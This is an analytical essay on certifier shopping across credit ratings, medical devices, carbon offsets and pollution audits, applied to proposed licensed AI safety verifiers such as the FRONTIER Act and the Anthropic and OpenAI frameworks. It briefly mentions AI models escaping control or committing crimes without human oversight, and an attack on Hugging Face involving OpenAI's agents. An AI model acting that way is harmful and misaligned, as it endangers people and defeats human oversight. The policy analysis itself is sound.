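Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit ratings until a smaller agency, Fitch, began to grow in the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly to see how its two larger rivals responded.

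Ratings from Moody's and S&P rose as Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−, for about one firm in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm with itself over time and controlled for its finances, the estimate fell to about one in nine and was statistically weaker.

Ratings also became less informative. In industries where Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated as speculative were, by one calculation, 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment-grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

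Models of ratings shopping don't explain this well, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every publicly issued US corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer could add a rating from Fitch but couldn't avoid a bad one from S&P. Becker and Milbourn think the new rival reduced the future profits Moody's and S&P could expect from a good reputation, so the two agencies took less care to protect theirs. If that is right, rivalry can weaken checks even when firms have little choice of examiner. But it does not refute the third view, because issuers still paid the fees.

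The finding is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's share in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no relation to ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. If Fitch grew fastest in industries whose finances were improving in ways that company accounts didn't capture, ratings would rise along with its share without any agency becoming more lenient. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule this out, partly by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 share alone, but given the disagreement, their result isn't strong evidence by itself.

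The evidence is more consistent for complex products, such as bundles of mortgages. Issuers of these products have a real choice because they can avoid an agency's rating by withholding the information it would need. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* studied new agencies that entered this market when the established ones had a very poor reputation. It reports that the newcomers gave higher ratings and that the established agencies' ratings rose where issuers shopped around. It found only "suggestive" evidence that the newcomers' growth made the established agencies more generous.

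The results for government debt are mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings.

Becker and Milbourn also mention two studies in which competition helped. Ratings of insurance companies improved when S&P entered a market that had a single agency. Competition also helped among stock analysts, who are paid indirectly by investors, not by the companies they assess. The analysts fit the third view well, but they also get much faster feedback, because their forecasts prove right or wrong within months.

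### When the payer changed

S&P's switch in 1974 from charging investors for bond ratings to charging issuers allows a more direct test of whether it matters who pays. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier, so in the years between, investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's for ratings of the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's during that period, and that the gap closed once issuers paid both. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that promised high fees or had low credit quality, where the temptation to favor issuers was greatest.

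No new rival caused that change, which supports the third view. But higher ratings are not always less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting default relative to agencies paid by investors, possibly because issuers who pay also share private information. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, in which case the new arrangement corrected its ratings.

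Charging the users instead can create a different bias. A study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that raters tend to favour the positions their paying clients already hold. An investor who owns a company's bonds doesn't want to hear that they are risky. Sophisticated investors in the rated company reduced this bias. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping inflates ratings but argues that removing the incentive to inflate them would not by itself make them accurate. An agency with no incentive to inflate ratings may still have no incentive to work carefully, a problem the accuracy pay in Gujarat was meant to address.

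### Medical devices in Europe

The European Union relies on private and public certifiers, called notified bodies, to approve medical devices. National authorities license them, and a certificate from any notified body lets a manufacturer sell the device throughout the EU. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

Two scandals exposed how lenient this system could be. In 2010, French inspectors found that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the company for years and said the company had deceived it. In 2012, undercover reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a dangerous hip implant and found a notified body willing to approve it. The reporters' case looks a lot like certifier shopping. But two scandals can't show how common leniency was or whether competition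 for clients caused it.

The EU responded with joint inspections of notified bodies, and in 2017 it passed a regulation requiring them all to reapply for their licences. A manufacturer still chooses its notified body, but it may not apply to two at once and must declare earlier refusals. The next notified body therefore learns of any refusal, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient one.

The number of certifiers fell. *Notified Bodies (NBs)* (2018), from the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, puts the number at 87 in its account of the earlier tightening. A survey for 2023 had data from 35 notified bodies, though others may not have taken part. Citeline's *EU Notified Body Designation Process* reported that a new licence would take about 20 months.

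Waiting lists grew quickly. According to Exponent (2024), an engineering consultancy, manufacturers' applications under the new rules rose from 1,661 in 2020 to 14,539 in 2023, while the certificates issued rose from 180 to 4,873. By the end of 2021 it was clear that notified bodies could not meet the original May 2024 deadline for moving devices to the new rules, according to their association, Team-NB (2023). In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to avoid a severe shortage of devices. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reported that reviews still typically took 13 to 18 months in the survey for 2025.

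A shortage of certifiers is only part of the explanation. Exponent also blames poor applications, and RAPS quotes an expert who said some notified bodies were starting to run short of work.

These figures measure only the burden of stricter licensing. Measuring its benefit would require evidence that notified bodies now catch more unsafe devices. The queue may have helped by giving notified bodies less reason to please their clients, since a body with more than a year of work waiting can lose a client and still have plenty to do.

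### Auditors and carbon offsets

A company that buys carbon credits usually relies on an auditor to confirm that the project behind them cut emissions. The project's developer chooses and pays that auditor. Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, argue that better auditing will not fix the carbon credit market. Giles used to run enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Coglianese is a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania.

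Giles and Coglianese examined 95 projects that earlier research had found to exaggerate their benefits, all registered with Verra, the largest voluntary registry. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 had validated at least one of these projects. Giles and Coglianese conclude that the fault lies mainly in the system, not in a few bad auditors.

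The 64% figure supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to. If one project in 20 exaggerated its emissions cuts and each auditor had validated 20 projects chosen at random, about 64% of auditors would have approved at least one bad project, even though 95% of all approvals were sound. Their other figure, that more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real cuts, is more damaging, because auditors as a group would then have a poor record.

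A supporter of the third view might propose the Gujarat remedies here, with Verra assigning the auditors and paying them from a pool. This may not be enough, because sellers, buyers and registries all gain when projects claim more credits, according to Giles and Coglianese's study, as quoted by the news site Drilled. In Gujarat the regulator wanted the true readings, or at least agreed to an experiment that produced them, whereas Verra's auditors would depend on an organisation that gains from issuing more credits.

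The repeat readings would also be harder to copy. An engineer can measure smoke from the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can measure how much forest a landowner would have cleared without the project. Two honest auditors may therefore disagree, and neither can prove the other wrong.

### What each remedy fixes

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hires its auditor directly. Most of the remedies below therefore have a short track record. The table shows the expected effect of each.

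| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Certifiers below a minimum lose their licence | Certifiers can still compete to be as lenient as the accreditor allows |
| Random assignment | Firms can't pick a lenient certifier | Bribes and careless work |
| Pooled fees | A certifier's pay no longer depends on pleasing the firm | A flat fee rewards doing as little as possible |
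| Back-checks | False reports become risky | Claims that nobody can measure twice |
| Limits on switching | Firms can't leave a certifier for being strict | The first choice of certifier |
| Certifier liability | Certifiers pay for the harm they let through | Harm that is late, widely spread or hard to trace |

Accreditation is the most common remedy, and its record is mixed. In 2010, New York's authorities audited every garage at least once, nearly 7,000 audits in all, and revoked 66 licences. Pass rates still rose with competition. Gujarat's regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and its auditors had to renew their certification every two years, but false reports were routine. Accreditation works much better with back-checks, because an accreditor needs a way to find out which reports are false. Stricter accreditation can also drive clients away, as it did in a simulation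 that excluded FSC's most lenient certifiers.

Limits on switching certifiers can either stop a client from leaving or force it to leave. A rule against leaving protects a strict certifier from losing its client. Compulsory rotation makes the client leave after a few years so that the two don't become too close, but it also gives the client a new chance to shop for a lenient certifier. Gujarat allowed an auditor at most three years in a row with the same client, and this did not keep auditors honest. A rule against leaving would do little in forestry, where managers rarely switch and do most of their shopping before their first certificate. Requiring clients to declare earlier refusals, as the EU now does for medical devices, seems better than either rule because it also protects the first certifier that refuses them.

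Liability appeals to people who distrust regulators because it doesn't require an official to watch the certifier. Suppose a thorough check costs an extra $5,000 and removes a 1-in-200 chance of harm worth $2 million. The expected harm is $10,000, so a certifier that always had to pay for it would do the thorough check. If victims can prove their case only one time in ten, the certifier expects to pay $1,000 and will skip the check. The process can also be slow. In the breast-implant case, French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent only in 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light. Climate targets add another difficulty, since it's hard to name a victim when a firm misses one.

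Random assignment and pooled fees fit the third view most closely, but someone must have the power to impose them. A government can impose them when certification is compulsory, as it would be under some proposals for AI verifiers. The body that runs a voluntary standard can do so only while firms value its approval enough to accept an examiner they did not choose.

SBTi could probably try this with the auditors who now check companies' base-year data. It could collect the auditors' fee along with its own, assign each company an auditor from an approved list, and have a second auditor repeat a sample of the work. The second auditor could easily check the furniture maker's gas bills, but its suppliers' emissions would be much harder to check. Some companies might instead take their targets to ISO's standard, where they could still choose their own examiner.

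## Proposals for licensed AI safety verifiers

Several US proposals from 2026 would require developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to undergo outside checks, with private organisations doing much of the checking. The proposals differ on who should write the tests, who should choose the verifier and what should happen when a model does badly.

### Outside checking today

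Federal checks are still voluntary. Developers work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute on tests before release, according to OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. The White House put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks, but OpenAI wants CAISI, a civilian body, to do it, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

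Private organisations also assess models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of them work from public information and products anyone can use. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are made public. A developer may therefore be able to prevent a bad result from being published.

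Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes AI auditing. He and his colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before release if someone steals it or staff use it without proper safeguards. They also want audit findings to expire when the main assumptions behind them no longer hold. Developers change their models so often that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

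Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit can prove. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the findings.

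Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses to help design biological weapons. In a low-level audit, the auditor might test the copy the developer supplies and trust that customers get the same one. At a higher level, the auditor would also check the developer's systems and interview staff. At the highest level, the auditor could confirm that the developer had not prepared a special copy for the test.

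The levels would help investors and insurers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, which buyers of forest products often can't do. But they describe how deeply an auditor looked, not how strictly it judged what it found. Two auditors at AAL-2 could see the same evidence and differ in strictness as much as FSC's certifiers do.

Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies, could withdraw accreditation from weak auditors. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. Compulsory audits could bring these organisations business, but they would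 also be subject to the stricter independence rules.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

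The bill has made little visible progress since the House referred it to two committees on the day of its introduction. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action in early September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

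A frontier model, under the bill, is one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The developer's duties depend on its size:

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | None required |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Compliance audit and a licensed IVO |

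A compliance auditor checks whether the developer followed its own published safety framework, while an independent verification organisation (IVO) judges whether the framework, and the way the company manages risk in practice, are good enough. A developer could therefore follow a weak framework faithfully, pass the audit and still get a bad report from its IVO.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs and could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. This may prove a weakness as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. A company that kept all its models below 10²⁶ operations would not need an IVO, however dangerous the models were.

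### What an IVO would judge

Under the bill, IVOs would check whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, certain crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model escaping control.

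This standard leaves a lot of room for judgement. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. One IVO expects the model to bring its users $5 billion in benefits and finds the risk acceptable. Another counts only the benefits that older models can't provide, arrives at $500 million and finds the risk unacceptable. The bill doesn't specify how to count benefits, so two IVOs could reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed about the danger.

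In its plan, each applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods and explains how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe corrective action and which experts it will use. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary can take advice from expert panels and sets minimum requirements for all assessments. Within those limits, a developer that picks an IVO also picks part of the standard it will face, so a single choice allows both standard shopping and certifier shopping.

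### From report to licence

An IVO must report at least every six months, and each report starts a fixed sequence:

- The IVO sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it has acted, or will act, on the recommendations.
- Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its response with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

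The first step matters most, because once the government has a report, the developer can't withhold it the way a bond issuer can withhold a bad rating. The IVO must also send a new report within seven days if it concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

An unfavorable report doesn't by itself stop a developer from releasing a model, but the developer must respond to the recommendations. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for offences such as refusing the IVO access, but no specific fine for rejecting a recommendation. The Under Secretary's rules could make corrective action compulsory in some circumstances. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days.

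The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out to fall short. The IVO can keep its licence if it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and the models fell short because the developer failed to act. For example, an IVO would keep its licence if it had warned that a model's safeguards against biological misuse were weak and recommended a good fix, which the developer ignored. It would lose its licence if it had missed the fault or recommended a fix that was too weak.

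This gives IVOs a good reason to report problems and recommend strong remedies, but only if someone discovers the faults they miss. The Under Secretary may order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, which could work like the repeat readings in Gujarat. But the bill doesn't require these assessments, and any that are ordered need not be random or done by a different IVO.

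Victims of a disaster would have little power to punish a careless IVO. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, unless its wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Victims would need "clear and convincing" evidence, and an IVO that met its legal obligations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Owners of damaged property could not sue it. French courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent over breast implants, but similar negligence would not make an IVO liable.

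There is a reasonable case for some protection, since few small organisations could insure against a billion-dollar claim. Brundage and colleagues also propose legal protection for auditors, but only for those who follow established best practices. An IVO that did sloppy work would be immune under the bill, although it could lose its licence.

### Choosing, paying and leaving an IVO

The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to "retain" an IVO, so the developer chooses which one. The Act doesn't state who pays, but a company that retains an auditor normally does. The Act bars developers from tying a compliance auditor's pay to the results, but it has no such ban for IVOs, whose judgements matter more. The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and the disclosure of funding, and could use them to close this gap.

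The bill has no rule on switching IVOs either. A developer that dislikes a harsh report could hire another IVO for the next one without waiting, giving a reason or declaring the change in advance. The Under Secretary would still have the first IVO's report and would probably notice the switch, but that would not prevent it, and an IVO might soften its next report to keep a client. The Under Secretary may make any other rules reasonably necessary to run the system, which could include limits on switching.

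The sponsors seem aware that the market could go wrong. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, their independence from the AI industry and the barriers to entry. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law, possibly before any IVO had finished an assessment.

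### Anthropic's answer to shopping

Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, published its own framework for regulation in June. The framework would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic also suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

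Under the framework, developers test their own models and publish a report on the models' risks at least every six months. They must also regularly engage at least one independent evaluator, which sees the unredacted report, questions the company and has access to its most capable models. The evaluator then publishes a review stating whether it disagrees with any key claims. It can publish almost anything that isn't confidential. Under the House bill, by contrast, the developer publishes the report and decides what to redact, although officials can challenge the redactions.

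Anthropic warns of certifier shopping, which it calls "evaluator shopping". It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that highly rated ones could be assigned to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also supports paying evaluators from government money or a common industry fund.

The Gujarat experiment combined random assignment and pooled money with repeat measurements, which Anthropic's version lacks. A rating based on public reasoning is a poor replacement, because an evaluator can write a thorough review of a test it ran carelessly. In the framework, Anthropic hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to carry out evaluations itself, which would let the agency check the evaluators' work.

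Both ideas are also optional. The only firm recommendation is that developers engage an evaluator, so they can choose which one unless an agency decides otherwise.

That choice could have large consequences, because Anthropic's framework proposes stronger government powers than the House bill does. If a developer's risk assessment or its evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophic harm, an agency could fine the company, forbid it to release further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. One optional safeguard against abuse would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. A developer with a lenient evaluator would then be fairly safe from agency action, unless the agency could show that the evaluator was biased or unqualified, or lacked time or access.

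### OpenAI's two kinds of assessor

OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June, would have large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with safety rules. Fathom has spent two years developing the IVO model, and its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls OpenAI's proposal the weakest of the main ones because developers would choose their own auditors, who would not be subject to the licensing and conflict-of-interest rules that would apply to IVOs.

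That criticism is only partly fair. The House bill also lets developers pick their own IVO, so the real difference is in the licensing. OpenAI's blueprint also has a second layer, which Fathom doesn't mention, in which organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess the most advanced developers using methods CAISI had developed. The assessors would look first at how far AI is speeding up its own development and whether safeguards are keeping pace. A developer might still look for a lenient assessor, but it would have less chance to pick an easier test.

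CAISI would also evaluate the most capable models before their release, once it had enough staff and expertise. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. That protects companies from queues like those that built up for medical devices in Europe, but it means an underfunded CAISI would check very little.

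### State measures

Some states have taken up the IVO model too. California's SB 813, an earlier attempt to give private verifiers an official role, failed. Virginia ordered a formal study of the model in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, according to Fathom. In Connecticut, the state sets the safety outcomes, independent experts check whether products meet them, and participating companies earn a signal of trust they can show customers.

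Fathom would keep schemes like this voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, but make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks. Although it advocates the model, it concedes that a competitive market of verifiers "fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one". The House bill comes closer to combining a competitive market with mandatory verification, which Fathom has doubts about.

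The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the clause targets. The June draft limited the ban to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill sets no end date. Connecticut's pilot might survive because it is voluntary and so imposes no duties.

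A single federal rule would prevent states from competing to offer the weakest rules, but it would also prevent any state from passing stricter ones for others to copy. Anthropic would accept limits on state law only if Congress passed a law at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's own framework. OpenAI supports replacing state frontier-safety laws with a federal one, although it credits those laws as the source of the rules it wants Congress to adopt.

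### The designs side by side

The last column is based on Fathom's description of the IVO model that Connecticut is trying out. Virginia has only ordered a study, so it has no design to compare.

| | Brundage and colleagues | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic | OpenAI | Connecticut's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the bar | Regulators, industry practice and the developer's own policies | Congress, with minimum rules from the Commerce Department | The law: no "significant risk" of catastrophe, in one option | Congress sets duties; CAISI sets assessment standards | The state |
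| Who writes the tests | The auditor, within a standard process | Each IVO, with government approval | The developer, then the evaluator for its own review | CAISI, for technical assessments | The verifier |
| Who picks the verifier | The developer, under terms that limit shopping | The developer | The developer, or an agency at random | The developer, for compliance audits | The company |
| Who pays | Open; they want alternatives to the developer | Not stated, probably the developer | Ideally government or a pooled fund | Not stated, probably the developer | Not stated |
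| Who checks the verifier | An "auditor of auditors" | The Commerce Department | An agency, by ratings and perhaps licences | CAISI, for technical assessors | The government, by licensing |
| What approval earns | Trust, and perhaps insurance or public contracts | Nothing beyond meeting a legal duty | No immunity from lawsuits | No blanket protection from lawsuits | A signal of trust for customers |

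The developer usually picks the verifier, and only Anthropic suggests taking that choice away. The proposals are less detailed on payment. Anthropic recommends a common fund but doesn't specify how much each developer would contribute or who would set the verifiers' fees. Nobody yet knows what a proper assessment of a frontier developer would cost.

The difference in the last row also affects what a company would want from a verifier. A furniture maker wants its climate target approved so that it can tell customers and investors. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer needs a report, but not necessarily a favourable one, and a good report brings no protection from lawsuits. The developer would still prefer a lenient verifier, because the government and the public will read the findings and each recommendation may cost money to carry out. In Connecticut, a company that expects a poor result can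 choose not to take part.

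## Whether rival AI safety verifiers would race to the bottom

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 into law on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which from 2029 will bar unregistered auditors from doing AI audits needed to comply with state law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813 requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028 (Stan, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). Verifiers will therefore probably be competing for clients before anyone has evidence from the AI industry on how competition affects them. For now the debate relies on arguments about incentives, a formal model and the record of other industries.

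### The case for competition

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments cannot write technical rules fast enough for AI, and that leaving the rules to industry lets companies decide how much risk the public should bear. They would divide the work. The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, each with its own methods, and every AI company has to hire one of them. (Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.)

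One of their examples is the risk that a frontier model helps someone make a biological weapon. An expert group would decide whether each applicant's tests give "high confidence" that the model's safeguards hold. One verifier might employ biologists to question the model, while another might train a second model to search for prompts that defeat the first model's safeguards. The group could license both and demand more of each as it learned what works.

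Verifiers in this system compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because a verifier that fails to achieve the outcomes the government requires loses its licence. If the licensing works, a developer can hire the cheapest verifier without getting a weaker check.

Hadfield and Clark mainly hope that competition will attract investment. A verifier that invents a faster test can sell it to every developer, and investors will back it because the law guarantees demand. Hadfield and Clark think public agencies are bad at taking such risks. Verifiers would also have a reason to expose rivals that cheat, and officials might have to supervise only five or ten verifiers instead of a thousand companies.

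Competition might even raise standards across borders. Each country would license only the verifiers it trusts, and a company would look for one licensed everywhere it wants to sell. Hadfield and Clark present this arrangement as a way to spare companies duplicate rules, but it also gives verifiers a commercial reason to satisfy the strictest large country. They acknowledge that a company can also push standards down by lobbying a country to accept the verifier it already uses.

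Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* promises a "race to the top" among AI companies. Those that pass would earn a seal, customers would prefer them, and safety would become a competitive advantage. But a single seal rewards a company for meeting the standard, not for exceeding it, which was the complaint about Shein and H&M. A more valuable seal also gives developers more reason to look for a verifier that will grant it. Ball's (2025) proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would make the seal even more valuable by protecting certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

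### The case against

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under most of these plans developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Verifiers would then have a financial reason to be lenient, because they would want to keep their clients. Gujarat's auditors reported false readings under the same arrangement.

Verifiers can depend on developers for more than fees. Stan describes an inquiry by the evaluator METR into an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents. The inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied for free, and METR worked with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Nothing suggests that this softened METR's findings. But a pooled fund that paid only verifiers' salaries would still leave them dependent on developers for computing power and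 access to models.

The forum essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluations achieve little unless the law requires action after a worrying result, and that evaluators sometimes have reasons to side with AI companies against such laws. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the first point because it would let officials suspend a dangerous model. The second point is less convincing for compulsory verification, because it would bring evaluators more work.

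Hadfield and Clark concede that verifiers might help their clients cheat. They cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and Boeing's 737 MAX, where the US aviation regulator had too little money to oversee checks it had left to the company. So both sides expect verifiers to be tempted, but they disagree about whether a licensor could stop them.

### A model of careful and careless verifiers

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, built a formal model of such a market, in which two companies race to develop a new AI capability. In the paper's main example, a company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

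Suppose the prize is worth 100 and safety work costs 1. If both companies do this work, each can expect half the prize minus the cost, or 49. A company that cheats against a safe rival wins the race and collects the prize sooner, so it can expect 0.4 × 1.5 × 100, or 60. Each is therefore tempted to cheat, but if both do, each can expect only 30.

A careful verifier catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and slows it to half the speed of a safe one. This lowers the expected gain from being unsafe to about 44, which is less than the gain from being safe. A careless verifier catches nobody but saves the cost of good tools and staff, which is also 1. Companies see which kind of verifier they face before they decide whether to be safe. In the cases of most interest, they are safe only if the verifier is careful.

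The government can pay verifiers a "bounty" of 1.2 for catching unsafe companies. Alternatively, it can make a "vigilant" payment of 1.2 in all cases and take the money back if it finds unsafe conduct that the verifier missed. The table shows a verifier's income after costs. Its last row adds a fee for approvals, which Bova and colleagues did not model.

| Payment | Careful verifier, so companies are safe | Careless verifier, so companies are unsafe |
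|---|---|---|
| Bounty for catches | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant payment | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fee for approvals | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A bounty fails because a careful verifier deters companies from breaking the rules and then has no violations to catch. It would collect nothing however large the bounty was. The vigilant payment rewards deterrence instead. A fee for approvals favours carelessness as much as a bounty does, but for a different reason. Careful and careless verifiers both collect the fee, and the careless one keeps more of it because it spends less on checking.

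Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 verifiers and 50 companies that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. With bounties, verifiers learned to be careless and companies stayed unsafe. With vigilant payments, many but not all verifiers became careful. After companies have been safe for a while, a verifier can cut its costs without anything going wrong at first.

The vigilant payment works this well only because the government in the model discovers every miss. If it discovered only one miss in five, the payment would have to be more than five times the extra cost of careful work.

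The model also assigns companies to verifiers, so companies can't shop around for a lenient one. Bova and colleagues expect that in a real market companies would pay more to verifiers they thought would favour them. The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licences resembles the vigilant payment, since an IVO keeps its business unless it has missed a fault. But the developer would still hire the IVO and probably pay it.

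### How AI differs from the precedents

| | Clients | Can a client do without approval? | Can someone repeat the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | 473 plants in the experiment | Not legally, but about 30% skipped a yearly audit | Yes, within days |
| Forests under FSC | More than 1,000 | Yes | Partly, by a second inspection |
| Subprime securities | 12 arrangers behind 80% of the deals examined | It can avoid a particular agency | Partly, but only a default settles the matter |
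| Climate targets under SBTi | More than 11,000 companies | Yes | Yes for the target, no for the distant result |
| AI under the FRONTIER Act | A handful of very large developers | No, above the thresholds | Yes for tests on a copy of the model, no for judgements about its benefits |

Forest owners and banks could opt out of strict rules. The law would require a very large AI developer to have a verifier, so the licensor could demand much more before anyone left. Developers could still avoid the requirement, for example by training models below the bill's computing threshold or moving work to another country.

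### Can the audience tell approvals apart?

Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) adds that the public cannot distinguish companies with excellent safety practices from those with mediocre ones. Verification would help only if people could also tell a thorough verifier from a superficial one.

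Under the accord that the White House reached with AI companies on 29 September 2026, the companies agreed to bring in outside assessors, but the text does not define independence or who may do the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design its safety controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this loophole open.

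Even an honest audit can be useless if its scope is too narrow. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, which required audits but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the most important reader of a report is the government, which can employ experts to examine it, so public confusion matters less than it does for forest labels. Confusion matters more in Connecticut, where the state may approve up to five IVOs and a certificate would help a company in court. A judge or jury there might have to decide how much each verifier's approval is worth.

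### Few clients for each verifier

The precedents on who picks and pays the examiner apply most directly to AI safety verification. AI developers would have more power over their verifiers than most forest owners or factories have over their examiners. A verifier with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left, and if five verifiers shared five developers equally, each would have only one client.

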